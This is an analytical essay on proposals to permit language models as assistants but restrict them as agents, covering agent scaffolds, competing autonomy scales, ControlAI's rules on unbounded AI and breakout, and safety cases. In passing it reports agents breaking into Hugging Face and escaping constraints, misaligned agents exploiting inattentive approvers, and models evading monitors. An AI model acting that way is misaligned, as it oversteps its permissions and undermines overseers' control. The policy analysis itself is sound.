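# Limiting the autonomy of permitted language models

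## Assistants, agents and the proposal to allow one but not the other

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and sell access to them for writing, answering questions and programming. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed laws or treaties to ban superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Governments adopting such a ban would have to decide what happens to the models that people already use. They could withdraw them, leave them alone, or allow them as assistants but restrict their use as agents. An assistant answers questions and drafts text while a person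 decides and acts. An agent carries out a series of actions itself, sometimes for hours and with nobody approving the individual steps.

In a November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would leave existing models in use. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also restricts research that would lead to stronger models. For the plan to work, the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training", where inference means running a finished model. They say the same about a model that could automate much of AI development,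 and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. Each year without an agreement adds more capable models to those it would leave in use, so limits on how people use them matter more the later a ban comes.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes the in-between position. Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which can be powerful and general as long as people stay "deeply and centrally involved" and do not delegate important decisions to it. Where such a system does act by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The chapter describes most current AI systems as having close human involvement, which fits chatbots better than the coding agents of late 2026. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes the conditions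 that no AI be "unbounded" and that none be capable of breaking out of its environment, according to the blogger starship006 (2024).

The compromise is appealing because people who want an answer or a draft would still get one, while systems that pursue a goal for a long time without supervision would face limits. However, an assistant and an agent can be the same model with different software around it.

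### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, and does nothing until a program calls it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how these calls work in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. In a single call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens, and software converts them back into text. A simple chatbot needs little more than this.

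The prompt can include a list of tools, each with a description and a format for requests. One tool in Codex runs a command on the user's computer and returns the output. The model only produces text, so it cannot run the command itself. It can write a request in the right format, for instance to list the files in a folder, and a separate program reads the request and executes it.

That program then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of another request, at which point control returns to the user. Engineers call this the agent loop, and the software that runs it a scaffold or harness. According to Bolin, the loop could repeat hundreds of times after a single instruction from the user.

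Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model's own output determines which step comes next. A script that has a model write an outline, checks the outline and then has the model write the document is a workflow, even if it runs ten thousand times a day. Agents are still fairly simple programs, which Anthropic describes as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

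The scaffold also provides memory. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole history every time. If each step adds about *k* tokens, the *n*th call sends about *nk* tokens, and the whole run sends about *kn*²/2. (The server can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt, which keeps the amount of computation roughly proportional to *n*.) Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and a long run would eventually fill it. When the history passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces it with a much shorter stand-in. In an early version, the user had to type a command to start this compaction. It now happens automatically, so a run can continue long after its full history has outgrown the window.

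The scaffold also contains the agent's permissions. Codex adds a message to the prompt stating which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user before running a command. A sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, backs up these instructions, but only for the command tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools from other sources must enforce their own limits. The user can also change the sandbox or approval setting during a conversation, so the same model may need a person's consent for one command but not for the next, even within the same task.

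Finally, one agent can direct others. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers arrangement, a central model splits a task into parts, hands each part to another model and combines the results. These sub-agents may run on the same weights as the central model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists this ability to recruit other AIs and to use tools among the features that agentic AI adds to a language model. It also lists the freedom to choose the means to a goal the user has set, and direct action on outside systems, such as making a payment.

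None of these additions alters the weights, and the software involved can be very small. The core of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a scaffold for repairing programs, is about 100 lines of Python. With Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, it resolved 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from GitHub. SWE-bench uses the same scaffold to compare models, giving each one only a command line. Codex can also run any model that sits behind a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). The mini-swe-agent developers report better results from switching at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, which come from rival companies, and in such a run neither set of weights is "the agent".

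The separation has a limit, because a scaffold lets a model act but the competence has to be in the weights already. A weak model run in a loop produces a long series of mistakes. Anthropic attributes the spread of agents to models that had become better at planning, using tools reliably and recovering from errors.

### One software fault, repaired twice

Suppose that a company's customers cannot log in after changing their passwords, and that a programmer wants help from a language model.

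When the programmer uses the model as an assistant, they paste the error message and the file that handles logins into a chat and ask what is wrong. The model suggests a cause and a corrected version of one function. The programmer reads it, finds it sensible, copies it into the file and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the programmer pastes the failure into the chat, gets a second version and tries that. The tests pass, and the programmer commits the change, which means entering it in the project's permanent record.

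For the agent run, the programmer types a single instruction. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives nearly the same example, a request to fix a bug in the "auth module", the part of a program that handles logins. The agent might open a few files and run the project's tests to find the failure. It would then change the code, test it again, correct a style error flagged by an automatic checker, and test once more before committing the result. In ByteByteGo's account, the model does the reasoning at each step, and the harness executes the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done.

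The model's weights are identical in both cases, and it may receive much the same text, consisting of the login code, a failing test and a request for a repair. In the chat window, the programmer gave the model this text and carried out its suggestions by hand, which the scaffold does in the agent run. An inspector who examined only the model would find no difference, so a rule that allows one and forbids the other has to refer to something outside the model: who ran the commands, who could have stopped them, or what the software had access to.

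Much real use falls between assistant and agent. A programmer can set Codex to ask before it runs a command, and then approve each request with a keystroke. The programmer decides on every step while Codex carries it out, but after dozens of requests the programmer may no longer be reading them. Reed and colleagues see that danger even where an AI only analyses and recommends. In theory a human makes the final decision, they write, but there is a clear risk that people will come to "just rubber-stamp" the suggestions. Whether running commands with approval counts as assistant use depends on how one grades autonomy.

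A restriction on agents would now affect a great deal of work. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers run them both individually and in large teams. Programming suits agents because, as Anthropic observes, automated tests show whether a repair works, and the agent can use the results to try again. If only assistant use were allowed, people would have to run the tests and retry the repairs themselves. The programmer with the login fault would lose perhaps half an hour, but a company that has hundreds of agents working overnight would have to stop working that way.

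Agents can also do damage that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reed and colleagues discuss agents that escape their constraints and do things that would be crimes if a human did them, citing a report in The Times whose headline described a rogue agent acting by itself.

### Rules on building, release and use

A law can restrict the building of a model, its release, or its use. The training thresholds of Scher and colleagues restrict building. So do the limits that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such rules don't restrict models that are already finished.

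Rules on release govern who gets a model and in what form. A developer can publish the weights, or keep them and let customers send requests over the internet. A developer that keeps the weights still runs the model and can limit its use by refusing requests. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in any scaffold. Keep The Future Human warns that people can remove most safety measures from an open model and generally do.

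Rules on use apply to people who already have lawful access to a model. They can cover which tools and accounts a person may connect to it, how long it may run and which steps need approval. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, to publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion article, notes that compliance would be voluntary and calls for enforceable limits on the authority that people give to agents. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act as fiduciaries, in the interests of the people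 they serve (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

Legal drafting often uses "deployment" to mean both releasing a model and using it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users "or applying it to certain real-world tasks". Under this definition, a company deploys its model whether it gives a million people access through a chat window or uses the model only on its own servers, with no outside customers. A law that forbids deployment without specifying which sense is meant could leave it unclear whether either case is covered.

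The most prominent American bill, which Sanders and Casar announced on the same day as the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, shows how the categories can blur. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, defined as those that perform at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks or that "can easily be modified" to do so. On a broad reading, some models already on sale might qualify. A harder question, which the summary leaves open, is whether adding a scaffold counts as a modification. If it does, a hundred lines of Python could make a lawful model unlawful, and the legality of the weights would depend on what other people might build around them. If it does not, a developer could assemble thousands of copies of a lawful model into a system that no single copy could match, and the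 definition might never apply. A proposed federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but that would change the model rather than limit its use.

Rules on building models and rules on using them also bind different people. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from the developer, who trains the model, through one or more deployers, who adapt it to a purpose, to the user. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a rule on building binds only a handful of developers. A rule on use applies to everyone further down the chain, including the programmer repairing a login fault, and to developers when they run their own agents. The discussion below covers rules on use, especially those that would let a permitted model answer but not act.

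## What autonomy means and how it differs from capability

A regulator needs a measure of autonomy to classify the case of the programmer who approves each of Codex's commands with a keystroke. Broadly, autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. This definition leaves open what counts as involvement, and whether to measure what a system could do alone, what its developer built it to do alone, or what its user lets it do alone.

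*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", where involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as a capacity to act "without external direction or control". The definitions differ for an agent that could finish a repair alone but whose software makes it stop for approval before every command. This agent would be highly autonomous under the second definition, because it has the capacity to act alone, but not under the first, because it is designed to wait for approval.

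### Capability, agency, generality and permissions

Capability is what a model can do with good prompts, the right tools and enough computing power. A small model that sorts incoming mail into folders has little capability, but it may run for years with nobody watching. A frontier model in a chat window can do far more, but its answers have no effect until a person acts on them.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an observation by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The single-prompt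 runs were more autonomous, but the Riemann proof was the greater feat. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, infers from Alpöge's part in the work that current AI could not have done it alone. But his part shows only that Claude did not do it alone, since how much a system did by itself is weak evidence of how much it could have done.

The word "agency" causes more confusion because authors use it for different things. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention, meaning any impetus to act, and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency in this sense. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In *Autonomy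 and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) define agency more narrowly as what a system can perceive and affect, which an engineer can list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word for the whole subject and make autonomy one of its four dimensions. A law that restricted "agency" without defining it might cover an agent's tools, its independence, or both.

Generality is the range of tasks and subjects that a system can handle. Waymo's cars drive themselves through cities but do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools could discuss almost any subject, but it only replied to users.

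Permissions are the tools, accounts, networks and funds that a deployed system can use. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that can update official records or send formal notices but does so only when an official triggers each step, so it has wide permissions but low autonomy. A model left to work for a week with only a proof-checking program has narrow permissions and high autonomy.

Safin and Balta judge agency relative to a task, so permissions are also distinct from agency in their sense. If a company gives a payment account to an agent that translates documents, the agent's permissions grow but its agency does not, because the account doesn't help it translate. This definition makes sense for an engineer choosing tools but suits a regulator less well, because an unneeded payment account becomes important once the agent departs from its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke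 into Hugging Face.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role. To show that the grades do not depend on the model, they imagine the same request at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and carries out the research. The agent can suggest search queries, summarise a report or complete a line of code, but it acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion. Microsoft Copilot is one of the paper's examples. Assistant use belongs at this level.

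At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the user decides whether to get access or skip it. The user can rewrite the agent's work or take it over at any time, so the software has to let them hand control back and forth and show each one's progress.

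At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit its output directly or take over. Google's Gemini Deep Research was at this level in mid-2025.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need consent. A level 3 agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The programming agent Devin is an example of a level 4 agent.

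At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it.

The programmer approving Codex's commands fits none of these neatly. Feng and colleagues list approval before every action as a level 1 control, but they also list planning by the user at that level, and this programmer typed one instruction and left the planning to the agent. The programmer can veto actions as an operator can, but knows only about as much as an approver does about what is going on. The scale combines who plans, who acts, who must consent and who can take over, which usually change together but don't have to. I would therefore not expect a statute that refers to "level 3 and below" to be very effective unless it also listed the controls.

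Safin and Balta adapt the same five levels for public offices, but at their level 5 a person still "monitors and can intervene", while Feng and colleagues allow only an off-switch. A system that never asks for anything, but that a supervisor can correct partway through a task, is therefore level 5 on Safin and Balta's scale and has no clear place on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, "human or AI", that makes the initial request, so an agent that consults another agent at every turn is at level 3 even if no person is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow that an agent's direction may come from another AI system. Anyone who borrows these definitions for a law about human control therefore has to specify that the user or the source of direction is human.

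Users may also approve an agent's actions without considering them. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent this rubber-stamping at level 4, and whether a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to get consent for risky actions, but they leave both questions open. They conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval.

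To find an agent's level in practice, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark, *T*, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, then offers advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes. If *T* is 80%, an agent that completes 85% of the tasks alone is at level 5, and one that completes 60% alone but 82% with approvals is at level 4.

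This procedure measures the least help an agent needs, which depends largely on its competence. An agent that sorts mail badly without any user involvement would miss the pass mark and receive a low autonomy level. A developer could raise an agent's level by putting better weights into the same software, without changing the user's role. The definition, however, concerns how an agent is designed, so a regulator who used this test to enforce it would partly be regulating capability.

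### Goals, means and reach

Reed and colleagues divide autonomy into two kinds, according to what a person delegates. Goal autonomy is the freedom to choose the aim, which they hold only the human user has. Solution autonomy is the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to an agentic AI. In the login example, the programmer decides that customers must be able to log in, and the agent decides which files to open and what to change. Reed and colleagues reserve "full autonomy" for an AI that makes and carries out decisions without human approval. This definition sets a threshold, so it gives no way to rank two agents that both fall short of it.

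Having a human set the goal gives less protection than it may seem to. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. A human chose the goal, but the AI's choice of means caused the disaster. Whether a task is a goal or a means also depends on an agent's position in a chain of agents. When a model divides a job among other models, the subtasks it chose as means become their goals.

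Safin and Balta add a second axis that measures reach. At agency level 1, a model only reasons about the text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as a sandbox for running code, and level 3 adds reading from outside sources. At level 4 the system can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Human approval does not change the level, because an approved payment is just as hard to reverse. An engineer can lower the level without changing the model by making the agent write to a draft that someone else must submit.

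In one of their worked examples, a public body receives documents and must email each to the right department. An expert once had to approve every email. The designers dropped that step as the classifier became more accurate, and the system now refers only low-confidence documents to an expert. It runs at autonomy level 5 for most documents and level 4 for the rest, so an inspector could not determine its level without knowing which document it was processing.

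Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from A.0, where a system acts only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, where a system has no goal, to GC.5, where it can generate its own goals. Between these are goals that the system must split into subgoals. GC.5 is the goal autonomy that Reed and colleagues reserve for humans.

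The fourth, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. If *i* numbers the impact from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive), and *e* numbers the environment as simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3), their table amounts to

E = *i* + *e* − 1,

with E.0 for any system that can only observe. Complete control of a simulation and slight influence on the physical world both come out at E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these numbers as a rough guide and expect them to need adjustment. The environments leave a gap, though, because an agent that sends payments over the internet is not in a simulation, does not work through human intermediaries and does not handle tangible objects. Many of the agents that a law would aim at are of this kind.

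### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about a chatbot that answers a question and about an unsupervised agent with a company's bank details, but they differ on the four cases below. Most entries in the table apply a definition's wording to a situation that its source does not discuss.

| Case | Feng and colleagues | Reed and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
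| A person pastes every command unread | Level 1 | Advice, though the model chooses the means | Autonomy 1, agency 1 | No clear autonomy level; mediated, E.2 to E.4 |
| A timer wakes a chat model each hour to write a report | Level 5 | Advice | Autonomy 5, agency 1 to 3 | A.1; mediated, about E.2 |
| A program coordinates a thousand short calls and installs the result | Level 5 as a whole | Full autonomy, with little choice of means | Autonomy 5; agency 1 per call, 4 or 5 as a whole | A.1 per call; unclear as a whole |
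| A model works unattended inside a proof checker | Level 5 | Wide choice of means, no outside action | Autonomy 5, agency 2 | A.4 or A.5; simulated, E.1 to E.3 |

In the pasting case, an administrator of a company's servers asks a chat model for help, copies each command into a terminal without reading it, and pastes the output back. Judged by the system's design, this is the lowest level of autonomy, because the chat software executes nothing. Safin and Balta illustrate their bottom corner with nearly the same case, a person who transfers the model's output to another system by hand. Yet the model's commands reach everything that the administrator's account can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to capturing this, since their mediated environments include those where a person contributes only the action. Their A.0 does not fit, because the administrator dictates nothing. Reed and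 colleagues would treat the model as an adviser and leave the company to prevent rubber-stamping through training and internal procedures.

Two autonomy scales would rate the hourly job very differently. Suppose a script collects the night's error messages, a model summarises them, and an engineer reads the summary in the morning. No user takes part in a run, so the job is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, like their unsupervised calculator. A stricter reader might object that the job plans nothing and hardly counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would put it near the bottom, because their level A.1 describes a system that can carry out a single automated task. Their scale rises with the share of the work that a system can do alone, so it mixes independence with breadth. Reed and colleagues would class the summary as advice, but they would call the job fully autonomous if a few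 lines of the script were changed so that it restarted servers according to the model's answer.

How to classify a thousand short calls depends on what one counts as the system. Suppose that a program sends each file of a large project to a model, collects a thousand corrected files and installs them. Each call lasts under a minute, keeps no memory and only reads and writes text, but the whole system rewrites a product with nobody involved. If the coordinator is an ordinary program, the programmer chose the steps and the model has little solution autonomy. If the coordinator is itself a model, it becomes the user of the others, and a thousand level 1 agents that wait for their operator together form a level 5 system. Safin and Balta handle this case best, because they hold that delegating to sub-agents raises the autonomy of the overall system.

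The Riemann proof is a useful starting point for the proof-checker case, although Claude did not produce it unattended. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, 2026. On the scale of user roles, Alpöge seems to have begun as a collaborator and ended closer to an observer, so a single label would be wrong for part of the project.

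The result was a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without sleep would take a person more than six months, so people could not realistically have approved each step. They checked the goal instead. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and several proof checkers then verified the argument. In Reed and colleagues' terms, humans kept control of the goal and left the means and their inspection to machines.

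Suppose that a similar model works for a month with no human input and no tool except such a checker. It is highly autonomous under every definition, but researchers disagree about whether that matters. Feng and colleagues think that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and accept full autonomy only where a system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited. The capabilities of a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis are not significantly limited, so it fails this test however well it is confined.

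Confining a model to Lean also needs care, because compiling a Lean file can run code contained in it. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their proof checkers on an inert export, so that malicious code in the sources could not affect them. A model that can only submit inert proofs for checking has less reach than one that can compile whatever it writes, although both might be described as working in Lean.

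### Model, system or conduct

Much of the disagreement is about what to grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system is able to do without oversight, Feng and colleagues what its developer designed it to do, and Reed and colleagues what a user has granted to it. Anyone writing a rule has to choose among these, because an inspector would have to examine something different for each.

Capability, generality and the complexity of the goals a model can handle are mainly properties of the model, although a scaffold can extend all three. An evaluator can test them before release. Despite its name, the assisted evaluation also largely measures the model, since its result depends on how well the model performs. A rule based on these properties would apply equally to the two login repairs, because both used the same weights.

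The five user roles, both of Safin and Balta's axes, and efficacy describe the deployed system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. An inspector can examine the deployed system's approval settings, its list of tools and the accounts behind them, and can treat a thousand coordinated calls as one system. The deployed system is therefore the natural thing to regulate under a law that permits a model but restricts agents. Such a law would still miss the administrator who pastes a chatbot's commands without reading them, because the system in that case is an ordinary chatbot.

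That administrator differs from a careful one only in conduct. Whether someone read a command, understood it and might have refused it is a fact about that person, and this is also true of the programmer who taps a key to approve Codex's requests. A rule on conduct could require people to review what they approve, but it would need evidence that they paid attention, and a log of keystrokes provides little.

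The choice also determines who has to comply. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models, while users know how they will use a model but may not know its limitations. A rule on the deployed system would often fall on the deployers between these two groups, who tend to be smaller and less technically capable than the developers.

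## Unbounded AI and acting beyond the environment

ControlAI's October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes two prohibitions that would restrict many agents without mentioning autonomy. One covers "unbounded" AI, and the other covers AI that can break out of its environment. The plan, whose first phase aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, would also cap general intelligence and forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems. The blogger starship006 thought the rule on AI improving AI was extreme but called the rules on unboundedness and breakout reasonable. Few people want AI that its makers can neither predict nor confine, so these two rules are hard to dispute in principle. Whether they would leave today's models available as assistants depends on the exact wording, which varies between ControlAI's documents.

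### How ControlAI words the prohibitions

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief that turns the plan into duties for a national regulator, calls an AI system unbounded if it has no safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause specified harms in a specified use. The brief describes it as a robust argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a safety case, and the brief's prohibitions would also cover models below the computing thresholds for a licence. If a developer breached them, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete the system and seek criminal penalties.

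Under this definition, unboundedness depends on what people can show about a system as well as on the system itself. A harmless model is unbounded until somebody makes the argument for it, and the same weights could be classified differently in two countries if their regulators wanted different evidence.

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, but AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and they may still be discovering new abilities a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to state before deployment what a system will and will not be able to do. This is easy for a network that was trained only on cancer scans and cannot run code. It is nearly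 as easy for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Miotti thinks it is also possible for general systems but says nobody has done it. A developer might, for instance, show that a model was not trained on any chemical data, or use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

The cancer scanner is safe because it cannot hack anything. For a general system, however, Miotti would accept a demonstration that it "will not generate" information about, say, biological weapons, and a model could meet that standard by withholding information it contains. The brief applies this more lenient standard to every system. The difference between lacking information and withholding it matters because frontier models contain a great deal that their developers have trained them not to reveal.

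The wording of the breakout rule varies more. In starship006's summary, the plan forbids AIs "capable of breaking out of their environment". Under the brief, AI systems must not be able to leave their designated environment or reach outside systems and networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the extent of this to be inherently unsafe. Access could therefore be unlawful even if the user and the owner of the external system have both agreed to it. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, repeats the sentence almost word for word but drops "be able to", so that systems "must not escape". Its explanation of the rule still concerns capability, since the stated purpose is to ensure that models do not become capable of evading security measures.

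Because the condition about the regulator's judgement comes at the end of the sentence, a court could apply it to external access alone or to escape as well. If it applied to escape, a system could lawfully leave its environment unless the regulator objected, which ControlAI surely does not intend. Neither the brief nor the submission specifies who designates the environment.

### What a safety case for a language model would need

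*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a general model that a company sells as both a chat assistant and a coding agent, the objectives might be that it gives an untrained person no real help towards a biological weapon, and that it does not break into computers its user has no right to enter. The developer needs an argument that the model meets each objective, for example because it lacks the knowledge or because filters catch the dangerous answers. The evidence could include tests of the model's abilities and attempts by outsiders to get past the filters. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, which might be one version of the weights, a short list of tools and a certain group of customers.

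*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it, or that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

Inability is the easiest of these to show. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers could use tests for dangerous abilities to argue that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Developers could probably still argue this for an old or small model. It would be hard to argue for the best models of late 2026, at least for hacking, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. Developers of those models would have to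 rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. Evidence for either is harder to get, since a safeguard has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

Restricting a model to assistant use would help with only part of the case. In a chat window with no tools, a model cannot open a network connection, so the developer can argue that it is unable to break into anything by itself, though this argument is weaker if a user pastes the model's commands into a terminal unread. But help with a biological weapon is as dangerous in a chat window as anywhere else, because a person uses the answer to do the harm. Such help is Miotti's main example of a capability of concern. A model that cannot act at all could therefore still break the rule against unbounded AI.

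Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report is the nearest thing to a safety case for a current general model. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents it as the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case on misalignment. The report covers sabotage by the model itself, but not what customers might do with the model's help. According to the talk's summary, the usual way of categorising safety arguments proved inadequate for today's models, and work on real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Anthropic has committed to similar reports for all later models that advance the frontier. These would still fall short of the brief, which covers every capability of concern. No developer appears to have published a safety case that addresses all of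 them for a frontier general model.

Read literally, the brief would ban the models themselves, not just their use as agents. It makes no exception for models already on sale and does not distinguish between answering and acting. ControlAI could reply that the burden of proof is meant to fall on developers, who would produce the missing safety cases once they had to. But the brief also forbids *developing* a system without a safety case, and before training there is no model to test. A developer could only predict the model's abilities, and Miotti complains that the science needed to do so does not exist.

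A safety case can cover a single deployment of a model, which suggests a less strict reading of "unbounded". A developer could make a safety case for its model in a chat window, with filters and no tools, without making one for the same model in an agent scaffold. If the regulator treated these as two AI systems, the assistant would be bounded and the agent unbounded, even though they share weights. Campaigners who want to keep assistants and restrict agents would get roughly what they want, as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. A safety case for an open-weight model would have to hold in every scaffold that somebody might build.

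### Narrow agents instead of general assistants

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, defines unbounded AI as AI whose capabilities people cannot justifiably bound tightly enough to rule out a catastrophe. Like ControlAI's definition, this one depends on what people can justify. A bounded system works in a particular domain, has little effect outside it, and obeys constraints on the damage it can do within it. The essay calls for assurance both that the system's effects are limited and that people can interrupt them in time. The ability to interrupt matters more when people are less certain about the limits.

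The essay conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", in which systems are strong enough to deliver the key benefits of superintelligence but too weak in other ways to cause a catastrophe. Such a system's abilities would be very uneven. A model for drug research, for example, would not need to know anything about politics or society, and without that knowledge it would be worse at manipulating people. The essay also mentions, not entirely seriously, a proposal for a scientific AI that knows only Sumerian. A second AI would pass on to it only texts about its field. If the scientific AI escaped, it could do little and would leave traces.

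The essay's approach is almost the reverse of the compromise between assistants and agents, which keeps a model general but takes away its freedom to act. The essay's approach would allow an AI to act as an agent, but only within a narrow field. An agent that repaired login faults and had little knowledge of anything else might be acceptable, while a chatbot that could discuss anything, including virology, might not be. It would also be easier to write a safety case for the narrow agent, since its developer could point to all the knowledge the agent lacks.

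A developer could also bound the whole system a model runs in without retraining the model, for instance by monitoring its reasoning. According to the essay, this works only if the model cannot get around the measures.

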